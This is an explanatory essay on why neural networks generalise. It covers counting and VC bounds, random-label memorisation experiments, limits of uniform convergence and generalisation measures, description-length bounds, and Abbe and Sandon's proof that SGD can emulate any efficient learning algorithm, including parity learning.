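# Can any simple model class explain why neural networks generalise?

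## What would it mean to explain generalisation by a simple model class?

A neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". A training procedure sets the weights using correctly labelled examples. Generalisation is the network's accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Modern networks generalise well on many tasks, but learning theorists do not agree on why. The same network with different weights could reproduce every training label and still be wrong on almost all other inputs.

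One possible explanation of generalisation is that training a network amounts to choosing from a class of functions simple enough that a modest amount of data is enough to identify a good one. If the same class applied to every network, it would explain generalisation in all of them. Whether that is possible depends on what simplicity guarantees and what else an explanation needs.

### Training error, test error and model classes

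A standard test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories. Each training example is an image paired with its label. A function here is any rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Its training error is the share of training examples it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The test error, the share it mislabels among examples kept out of training, estimates that probability. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that this setup assumes old and new examples are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution.

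A network's architecture determines how the weights combine with the input, so each setting of the weights gives one function. Training starts from an initial setting, usually random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a few examples at a time, computes which small change to the weights would most quickly reduce a numerical penalty for wrong answers on those examples, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

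A model class is a set of functions together with a rule for choosing one of them from data. Suppose the task is to judge whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is then a point in a square, and one possible set of functions contains all the ways of cutting the square in two with a straight line. The most basic rule chooses the function with the lowest training error.

### What a small class guarantees

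Let H be a class containing |H| functions, fixed before anyone draws the data, and let n be the number of training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all n examples has true error at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the proof, call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad function labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and all n examples in the sample with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

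Only the logarithm of the class's size enters, so a class can be enormous and still count as small. Take inputs of 30 bits. A parity function picks some of the 30 positions and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. There are 2³⁰ ways to pick the positions, hence a little over a billion parity functions. For a target error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires (20.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 238 examples. (That is a count of data, not of computing time, and gradient descent on ordinary networks has great trouble finding parities.)

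Now let H contain every function from 30 bits to a single bit. Each of the 2³⁰ inputs can take either label, so the number of functions is 2 raised to the power 2³⁰, and its natural logarithm is about 744 million. The formula then requires about 7.4 billion examples, although only 1.07 billion different inputs exist. A better proof would not solve this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for any learning method whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a target function and distribution for which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though another learner would get the same target exactly right.

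A class can also be simple because of how its functions are weighted. Suppose each function h has a positive weight w(h), and the weights add up to no more than 1. The same proof then works with ln(1/w(h)) in place of ln|H|. One convenient way to set the weights is to fix a language in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a function with a b-bit description the weight 2^(−b). Learning a function that takes 40 bits to describe then requires about 308 examples for the accuracy above, even if the class is infinite. From here on, a low-complexity class is one that is small enough, or weighted heavily enough towards some functions, that a good function can be found from a modest number of examples.

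For infinite classes without weights, theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. As Sterkenburg (2023) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a class is learnable from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for this measure. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. A small class can also consist entirely of complicated functions, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, and the same guarantee holds because it depends on the simplicity of the class as a whole.

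The set of all functions a network can express is too large for the formula to explain why the network generalises. A network with a million weights, each stored in 64 bits, can express at most 2^(64,000,000) functions. For a class of that size, the formula requires about 444 million examples, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. Training also does not seem to restrict networks to a small subset of these functions, since they can fit even randomly assigned labels. If a low-complexity class explains their success, it must be some other class, or a weighting that strongly favours a few functions and leaves the rest possible.

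### Why smallness is not enough

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. It uses arithmetic modulo 19, which has only the numbers 0 to 18 and replaces every result with its remainder on division by 19. An unknown function f maps each of these numbers to one of the same numbers. Given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the problem is to predict f(0).

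Consider two classes:

- H₁ contains the functions a₁x + a₀.
- H₂ contains the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀.

H₁ and H₂ each have two free coefficients with 19 possible values, so each class contains 361 functions. Exactly one function in each class fits the observations. In H₁ it is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, and in H₂ it is f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives f(0) = 9. The formula uses 361 for both classes, so it gives both the same guarantee.

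Most people feel that H₂ is rigged, and it is, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from a polynomial they had built around the three observations. But somebody could have written H₂ down in advance, and its guarantee would then have been as good as that of H₁. The classes differ in which true functions they can fit. If the true function is x, every member of H₂ is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because a cubic polynomial has at most three roots modulo 19. If the true function is the cubic, every member of H₁ does just as badly. A small class protects against overfitting, where a function does well on the training data and badly on new data, but not against underfitting, where no function in the class does well even on the training data.

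The larger class of all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less includes both candidates, but it no longer gives a prediction for f(0). Nineteen of these polynomials fit the three observations, one for each possible value of f(0).

This is an instance of the No Free Lunch theorem, which in its simplest form is a counting argument. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have observed m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations, and at any unobserved input exactly k^(n−m−1) of them take each of the k values. In the example, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data, and 19¹⁵ of them (about 15 quintillion) give each candidate value for f(0). A learner who weights all functions equally therefore learns nothing about f(0) from the three observations, and would still learn nothing from observing all eighteen other inputs.

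Appealing to past experience does not get around the count. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as an input and the function that solved it as the output, and the same arithmetic applies: however many problems a learner has solved, every function remains equally represented among the possibilities for the next one. Some preference has to come from outside the data. (Their own candidate is Solomonoff induction, which weights all computer programs by their length.)

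Low complexity can explain why a network's accuracy on the training data carries over to new data. The network's success also depends on the model class containing good functions for the problems people actually pose. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that classical theory has theorems for the first part but only informal judgement about the domain for the second.

### Four requirements on a match

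Networks add a further difficulty, because SGD adjusts weights and never consults a list of functions. To use a low-complexity class as an explanation, one has to show that the networks learn as if they were choosing from it. Call such a result a match between the class and the networks. It has to meet four requirements:

1. The class learns what the networks learn, from a comparable amount of data.
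2. It fails where they fail.
3. It is simpler than the networks.
4. Its definition comes before the result that it is meant to explain.

"Comparable" usually means that the two amounts of data differ by at most a polynomial factor, one that grows like a fixed power of the input length. An exponential factor can be much larger. For 30-bit inputs, 30² is 900, while 2³⁰ is about a billion. It is therefore not enough for a learner to find the right function eventually. The post *Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026) describes a type of very wide network that can eventually learn any function, but needs exponentially many examples when the labels depend on several layers of logical steps.

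The requirement about failures is easy to forget because a stronger learner looks like a better explanation. For example, the class of parity functions has an excellent guarantee that needs only 238 examples, and simple algebra finds the right parity from the data. But using this class to explain ordinary networks would wrongly predict that they learn parities too. A learner that beat every network on every problem would satisfy the first requirement without explaining why networks succeed on some problems and not on others.

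The class needs low complexity in the sense above, so that one can calculate how many examples are needed to learn it. It also needs a definition that one can state and analyse without training a network. Without this third requirement, one could simply define the class as "whatever these networks learn".

The proof of the bound assumes that the class was chosen without knowledge of the sample. Suppose a table stores the correct labels for 238 training examples of a parity function and outputs 0 for every other input. Its true error is close to one half. If we declare, after seeing the data, that the class contains only this table, then |H| = 1 and the formula wrongly gives an error below 1.3%. The same problem arises with weighted classes, since Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that a suitable choice of language can give any function a three-bit description. The language must therefore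 also be chosen independently of the training data. A theorist who defines a class to fit the problems a network is already known to have learned makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

### One class for all networks, or some class for each family

The claim that a simple model class explains generalisation can mean either that one class matches every network or that each family of networks has some class that matches it. A family is a set of networks restricted by architecture, starting weights, weight penalty or training method. The first meaning implies the second, but not vice versa.

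The case for a single class usually rests on the idea that real-world data and neural networks both tend towards simplicity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them, and that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity. The main obstacle is Abbe and Sandon's (2020) proof, in *On the universality of deep learning*, that SGD on suitably built networks can efficiently learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parities.

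Matching each family of networks with its own class is a weaker aim. It is worthless if a family can be a single network, because the class can then be defined as the functions that network learns. Such a class matches by construction and doesn't help with any other network. The claim has content only when the family is broad and is defined without reference to what its members learn.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves a match of the substantial kind for a family of infinitely wide networks of fixed depth, with a particular scaling of the weights and Bayesian updating in place of SGD. These networks learn a target function from polynomially many examples exactly when some network of polynomial size can compute it to small error. With a different scaling, the same architecture relies on a fixed measure of similarity between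 inputs, and it needs more than polynomially many examples to learn parities that small networks can compute. A definition of the family must therefore specify more than the architecture.

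## Why do measures of a network's own complexity fall short?

A network architecture can express too many functions for the counting formula to explain why the trained network generalises. Theorists therefore looked for smaller measures of complexity, first in the set of functions that training can reach and later in the trained weights. Several results from 2016 onwards ruled out most of these measures. The strongest remaining candidate is the length of the shortest description anyone can find of the trained network, and researchers disagree about whether it explains generalisation or only confirms it.

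### The same network can generalise or memorise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and then trained them again with random labels in their place. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "airplane", so nothing in the images could help to predict the label of a new one. The architecture, the number of weights and the settings of SGD stayed the same. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

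| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. All four networks have between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights. With random labels, they memorised the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, which is 10% for ten categories. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. The networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and images of random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in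 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

Regularisation, which is any device that discourages complicated solutions, seems to explain little of why networks trained on true labels generalise. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the random cropping of images, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

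The gap is the difference between a network's true error and its training error. If a theory sets an upper limit on the gap using only facts that stay the same when the labels change, such as the architecture, the number of examples, the training method and the images, that limit must also hold for random labels. With random labels, the Inception network's gap in the experiment is about 90 percentage points. The theory's limit for the true labels therefore can't be lower than about 90 points, although the actual gap is about 14.

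This argument rules out the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as explanations of generalisation. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on average, and uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, whatever the labels are. The fit to random labels also shows that SGD is not confined to a small class of functions. A later version of the study, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure: if it has the same value on true and random labels, it cannot explain generalisation.

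A measure can still pass the test if it depends on the labels. The obvious choice is to compute it from the trained weights, since these differ between a network that has learned and one that has memorised.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Many bounds of this kind use the margin, the amount by which the network's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for any other label. In these bounds, the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below some threshold, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as the threshold and √n increase.

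Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as 1/n^0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by about 63% but makes the bounds almost five times as large.

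The cause was the growth of the weights, whose distance from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds also contain the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch an input), which grew in proportion to n. Together these grew faster than the √n in the denominator. The runs used a single example per step of SGD. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but the true error fell without them.

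Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the fault in these bounds lies in the proof technique they share, uniform convergence, rather than in how they measure the weights. A uniform convergence bound guarantees that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where even the smallest useful class, the functions that the training method actually produces on typical samples, is too large.

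Each example in it has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input with two parts. The signal part is a few coordinates equal to 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is D further coordinates, each an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example, which leaves it with the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. To classify an input, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and reports the sign. The answer is right if the total, multiplied by y, is positive. There are three cases to work out:

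- On a training example, the signal contributes 4. The example's own noise is also part of the weights, and contributes about 32. The total is about 36.
- On a new example, the signal again contributes 4, but the noise has nothing to do with the noise in the weights and contributes roughly 0. If D = 1,000n, its typical size is about 1, so the classifier errs on fewer than one new example in 10,000.
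- On a training example with the sign of all its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so a sample with reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can fail on a small share of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every function at once. If it fails on at most a quarter of samples, then at least half of all samples satisfy it together with their reversed versions. The classifier trained on such a sample has almost no true error but gets every example in the reversed sample wrong, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 1 between true error and error on a sample. A bound that large is useless, even though every function in the class generalises almost perfectly.

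Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a real network. The network had to tell apart two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, with half the inputs on each. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on n examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label. The moved points again form an ordinary sample, but the network misclassified all of them. Near each training point, the learned boundary bulged far enough to put nearby parts of both spheres on the same side, while near new points it mostly ran between the spheres.

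They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale and intricate close to the training points. Their theorem shows that, in a problem constructed for the purpose, uniform convergence can fail for bounds that limit the gap in both directions. They also show that standard one-sided PAC-Bayes bounds, to which Wilson appeals below, have the same difficulty. The theorem does not establish the conjecture for photographs, and it does not cover training with explicit regularisation. Setting the classifier's noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few weights, a low error and a good bound. But that bound applies to the simplified classifier, and in this example no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original one.

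### No measure is accurate everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) computed more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the training settings. Some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from theirs, looking at the worst case as well as the average. Each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation under at least one set of conditions.

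Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that this is partly unavoidable. They consider any bound that estimates the true error from the trained function and the training sample. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it comes close to the true error for every training method and every data distribution. They assume an overparameterised setting, which they define as having too little data for any method to learn all the targets under consideration.

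The core of the proof compares two learners on d inputs that a class of VC dimension d can label in every possible way. The true labelling is random, and each learner gets at most d/2 examples. The first learner always outputs the same function if it fits the sample, and this function happens to be the true labelling, so its true error is 0. The second picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample. It has to guess on at least half of the inputs and gets about half of those wrong, so its true error is about 1/4 or more. In both cases the formula is applied to a random labelling and a sample that agrees with it, so it can't distinguish the two learners. No estimate can be closer than 1/8 to both 0 and 1/4. The failure affects about half of all combinations of learner and distribution in this setting.

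A formula that also accounts for the training method can do better, but not always. For example, two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity has a true error of either 0 or 1/2. If the learner favours certain parities and learns those well, but has fewer examples than input bits, a sample that fits a favoured parity could also have come from one outside the favoured set. The learner outputs the same parity either way. Gastpar and colleagues prove, for learners whose favoured parities form a linear space, that no formula can come within 1/4 of the true error with 86% probability for every possible target. This result is relevant to at least some networks, because Abbe and Sandon's construction learns parities by SGD.

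These results show that a bound can be tight throughout the overparameterised setting only if it includes an assumption, either about which data distributions can occur or about what the training method cannot learn. They don't show that any particular bound is loose for a given network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues accept that others may not care about uniform tightness, since one can usually check whether a bound is tight in the case at hand, but they would like the assumptions to be stated as part of the bound.

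### A preference for short descriptions

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) agrees that the size of a class cannot explain why networks generalise, but denies that this calls for a new theory. One can keep every function in the class and prefer the simple ones among those that fit the data, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

The standard illustration is a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more heavily at higher powers of x. If the data points lie on a straight line, that line is the good fit with the smallest penalty, and the higher coefficients stay near zero. If the points are pure noise, the higher coefficients grow until the curve passes through the points. So the polynomial can memorise noise and still generalise from structured data, just as the networks did. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a statistical model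 that predicts from similarities between inputs, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels, so memorisation is not unique to neural networks.

To get a guarantee out of such a preference, Wilson uses the weighted version of the counting formula, in a form that allows for training errors. Let K be the length in bits of a description of the trained network, in a language fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

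true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of any one function chosen in advance exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). As in the earlier proof for weighted classes, we set this probability to 2^(−K)δ for each function and solve for t. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all functions at once, including the one training produces.

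Suppose a network has a description of 100,000 bits and trained on a million examples, and let δ = 0.01. Then K ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Dividing their sum by two million gives 0.0347, and the square root is about 0.19. With a training error of 3%, the true error is at most about 22%. (If the network makes no training errors at all, the earlier formula, without the square root, gives about 7%.)

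In practice, K is the size of the file that stores the network, with a small correction, and the network has to be very compressible for the bound to be useful. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, which take up nearly 53 million bits at 32 bits each. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this makes the second term of the bound about 19, although the error can't exceed 1. The term drops below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who nevertheless achieved this and bounded the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% probability. Their method belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which saves bits by describing a whole spread of good functions instead of a single one. Similar bounds exist for large language models.

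The bound also passes the random-label test. A network that has memorised n random labels from ten categories is in effect a record of those labels, so its description almost always needs at least about n log₂10 bits. The square-root term is then at least √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, however large n is. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous on random labels, as it should be.

A bound based on description length works less well when the data mix pattern and noise. Suppose there are two categories, a random tenth of a million training labels are wrong, and a network fits them all. The network's description has to record which labels are wrong, which alone takes about 469,000 bits. The bound on its error is then at least 0.40, even if its error on new, equally noisy examples is as low as 0.10. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is a more extreme case. Their argument extends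 to bounds that give each function its own value, so for most samples no choice of description language yields a useful bound for that classifier. Getting one would require removing the memorised noise first. Wilson replies to this kind of worry that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that some recent bounds do not use this sort of compression.

### Certificate or explanation?

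Anyone can check a network's accuracy on examples kept out of training. With 10,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% probability that the true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. The code-length bound in the worked example above had a margin of 19 points. It is a much weaker guarantee, so its value depends on whether it helps explain why networks generalise. Gastpar and colleagues remark that a check on held-out examples gives little insight into why a method generalises, whereas a good theory would predict how learning methods behave under many conditions.

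The code-length bound gives some insight by proving that a trained network with a short description and a low training error has a low true error. It also accounts for the difference between true and random labels. But it does not explain why the description turned out to be short. The language is fixed before the data are seen, while K is measured on the finished network. Wilson notes that the network itself need not have the preference for short descriptions that the bound uses, and that a mismatch only makes the bound looser. The bound therefore applies widely, but its proof contains no information about training.

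Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point by considering the data. Bounds of this type are tight only if some function that fits the data has a short description in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem. Lotfi and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem does not prove.

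The length of the shortest description also depends on the programming language. Wilson argues that changing the language alters this length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But it is not negligible for CIFAR-10, where the limit is 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A five-kilobyte translator would use up more than a quarter of that.

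To explain generalisation with the bound, someone would have to show, before training, on which problems a network will find a function with a short description. Wilson relies on the view of Goldblum and colleagues that networks and real-world data are both biased towards such functions, and some measurements bear on this view. The bound cannot settle the question, because it applies to a good function regardless of how it was found. With a few hundred examples, for instance, the bound would guarantee that the correct parity function on 30 bits generalises, even though ordinary networks fail to find that function.

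## How can gradient descent be made to run any efficient learning algorithm?

To prove that SGD can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn, Abbe and Sandon designed networks whose training steps carry out that algorithm's steps. Ordinary networks' failure to learn parities is therefore not a limit of SGD itself.

### The theorem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Trying all 2ⁿ parity functions one by one takes exponential time. Theorists call polynomial time efficient and exponential time inefficient. This distinction is crude, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps or has an enormous constant factor still counts as efficient.

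Suppose an algorithm takes polynomially many random examples of an unknown function from n bits to one bit, runs in polynomial time, and labels new inputs with accuracy α. Abbe and Sandon prove that some polynomial-size network, trained by SGD with one example per step, reaches the same accuracy minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. Training takes polynomially many steps, and computing the starting weights takes polynomial time.

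The starting weights may depend on the algorithm but not on the target function. If they could depend on the target, the theorem would be trivial, because one could set the weights to compute the target before training. For parities, the same starting weights have to work for all 2ⁿ possible targets.

The theorem covers what an algorithm can learn, which is less than what a network can compute. Polynomial-size networks can compute every function computable in polynomial time. But Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that no efficient algorithm can learn all of these functions from examples if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

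### Learning parity by elimination

To find a parity function is to find n unknown bits s₁, …, sₙ, where sᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to the chosen set and 0 if it doesn't. Every labelled example gives one linear equation in these unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Take three bits and these examples:

- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

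Adding the equations for 110 and 111 gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the function is the parity of the first and third bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, and it takes polynomial time. With n + k random examples, the probability that the equations have more than one solution is below 2^(−k), so 40 examples determine a parity on 30 bits with probability above 99.9%. The counting formula gave 238 because it allows for wrong functions that are nearly right, whereas a wrong parity is wrong on half of all inputs.

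An ordinary network does much worse. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) trained a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images. Each image was a 13-by-13 grid of squares, black or white at random, and the label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, whereas Gaussian elimination needs only about 180 examples to learn a parity function on 169 bits.

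### Storing examples in the weights

A learning algorithm that processes examples one at a time keeps some bits of memory, and for each example it computes their new values from the old values, the input and the label. If the algorithm is efficient, a circuit of polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can do this computation. Abbe and Sandon build the circuit into the network and use other weights as the memory. They then have to make SGD change exactly the right memory weights without changing the circuit.

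Protecting the circuit is the easier part. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. Abbe and Sandon choose a function that equals x³ between −1 and 1 but is flat at 2 for totals above 3/2 and at −2 for totals below −3/2. The value 2 stands for "true" and −2 for "false". An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The function is flat at all of these totals, so the slope of the loss with respect to the circuit's weights is zero. SGD changes each weight in proportion to that slope, so the circuit's weights never change.

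Each memory bit is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the output, one pushing the output towards 1 and the other towards −1, and each has a control unit that the circuit sets. A control value of 2 cancels the signal on the path. The next unit then receives 0, where x³ and its slope are both zero, so no weight on the path changes. A control value of 0 opens the path. Abbe and Sandon tune the learning rate so that, if a path is open and the network's answer is wrong, a single step of SGD multiplies every weight along the path by −1, which flips the stored bit.

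If the answer is right, though, the loss is at its minimum, every slope is zero, and the network can't store anything. An algorithm that recorded only the examples the network got wrong might end up with an unrepresentative sample. There is also the difficulty that the label is not among the network's inputs and affects the weights only through the loss. Deliberate wrong answers solve both problems. During the learning phase, each example goes through these steps:

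1. The network receives the input together with a random bit, which serves as a guess at the label.
2. The circuit works out what the memory should contain if the guess is right, and opens a path for every bit that has to change.
3. The network outputs the opposite of the guess.
4. If the guess was right, the output is wrong and SGD writes the new memory. If the guess was wrong, the output is right and nothing changes.

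The network records each example with probability one half, regardless of what the example is, so the recorded examples are still a fair sample. Training therefore takes about twice as many examples as the original algorithm. Randomised algorithms can use a second random bit. Once the memory holds enough examples, the circuit stops changing it and starts outputting its best answer.

For parities on 30 bits, the memory needs room for 30 inputs with their labels, which take 930 bits, and a small counter. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a sum of stored inputs. For example, if 110 and 011 are in memory, both with label 1, then their sum is 101, and its label must be 1 + 1 = 0. Otherwise, the network tries to store the new input by the procedure above. After about 60 examples, the memory usually contains enough inputs to produce every other one, and all answers from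 then on are correct.

The construction is not meant for practical use. Each open path contributes very little to the output because the signal is cubed repeatedly along the way, but the contributions must add up to exactly 1 or −1. The network therefore needs many open paths, which Abbe and Sandon provide by adding spare memory units, at least 10⁷⁹ of them. This number is a constant, so the network's size still counts as polynomial. With an exponent of 11/9 instead of 3, about a thousand spare units would be enough.

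The theorem does not depend on infinitely precise arithmetic, although the first version of the construction uses exact cancellation and sign flips. A second version tolerates an error of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at every step, where t is the number of examples. Its units do not respond to very small inputs, and SGD writes to each memory unit only once. The network outputs 1/2 during learning instead of guessing, so that both labels produce a gradient. A label of 1 doubles the weights on the open path, and a label of −1 multiplies them by −2.

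The same starting network can also work for many problems. For any fixed power c, Abbe and Sandon describe starting weights that work for every problem some algorithm can learn with nᶜ examples and nᶜ steps per example. The circuit runs all programs of up to log log n bits side by side, tests them on further examples and keeps the most accurate. This limit eventually exceeds the length of any given program, but it grows extremely slowly. For inputs of a million bits, it is about 4 bits, with logarithms to base 2.

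### Why averaging hides a parity

The construction depends on seeing examples one at a time. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples before each step. With a little noise, it cannot learn parities, whatever its starting weights.

To prove this, Abbe and Sandon measure how much the possible target functions resemble one another. Write the labels as +1 and −1. For a random input X and two target functions F and F′, drawn independently, the cross-predictability is

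CP = E_{F,F′} [ (E_X F(X)F′(X))² ].

The inner average is the correlation between the two functions, and the outer one averages its square over all pairs. If the target is always the same function, CP is 1.

Let F be the parity of a set of positions S, and F′ that of a set T. Their product is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, this product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so the correlation is 0. If S and T are the same, the correlation is 1. CP is therefore the chance that two random sets are the same, which is 2^(−n), or about one in a billion for 30 bits.

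Suppose one network trains on a parity and an identical one trains on labels set by coin tosses, which leave nothing to learn. For any one weight, the averaged gradients in the two cases differ by the correlation between the target parity and a function h that depends only on the network's current weights. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of h with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of h². For a typical target, the difference is therefore only about 2^(−n/2) times the size of h, or 1/32,768 of it for 30 bits. Noise well above this level makes the two training runs almost impossible to tell apart.

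The general bound adds up these differences over all steps:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of fresh examples in each average, and J, the "junk flow", is the total size of the gradient steps when the labels are coin tosses. If J/σ is polynomial, accuracy falls to chance when CP is tiny and m is very large. Abbe and Sandon prove a sharper result for parities. For large n, noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10) prevents full gradient descent from learning them for almost 2^(n/10) steps. The same amount of noise in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination.

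With m = 1, the last factor is at least 1, so the bound normally rules nothing out. This is consistent with the universality theorem, because the gradient from a single example contains details that averaging over many examples would cancel out.

Computer scientists have studied this weakness since the 1990s under the name statistical-query learning. A statistical-query learner receives only averages, never individual examples. Each query specifies a function of input and label, and the answer is that function's average over the whole distribution, accurate to within a set tolerance. A noisy averaged gradient is an answer of this kind. Unless the tolerance is extremely small, learning parities from such answers takes exponentially many queries.

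Parities of only a few positions are easier. For parities of k positions, CP is about one divided by the number of possible sets of k positions, which is 1/4,060 for three positions out of 30. Full gradient descent can learn these functions efficiently exactly when k stays bounded as n grows. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, expect the functions people want to learn from images and sounds to be of the easier sort, though their argument is informal and not based on measurements. What an image shows is correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, so a random network has some correlation to start from.

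The lower bound also does not cover ordinary training, which uses SGD. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD fails to learn parities if the noise is larger than their construction can tolerate, or if each step updates too few weights. They conjecture that random starting weights are enough to make SGD fail, even without added noise.

### Batch size against precision

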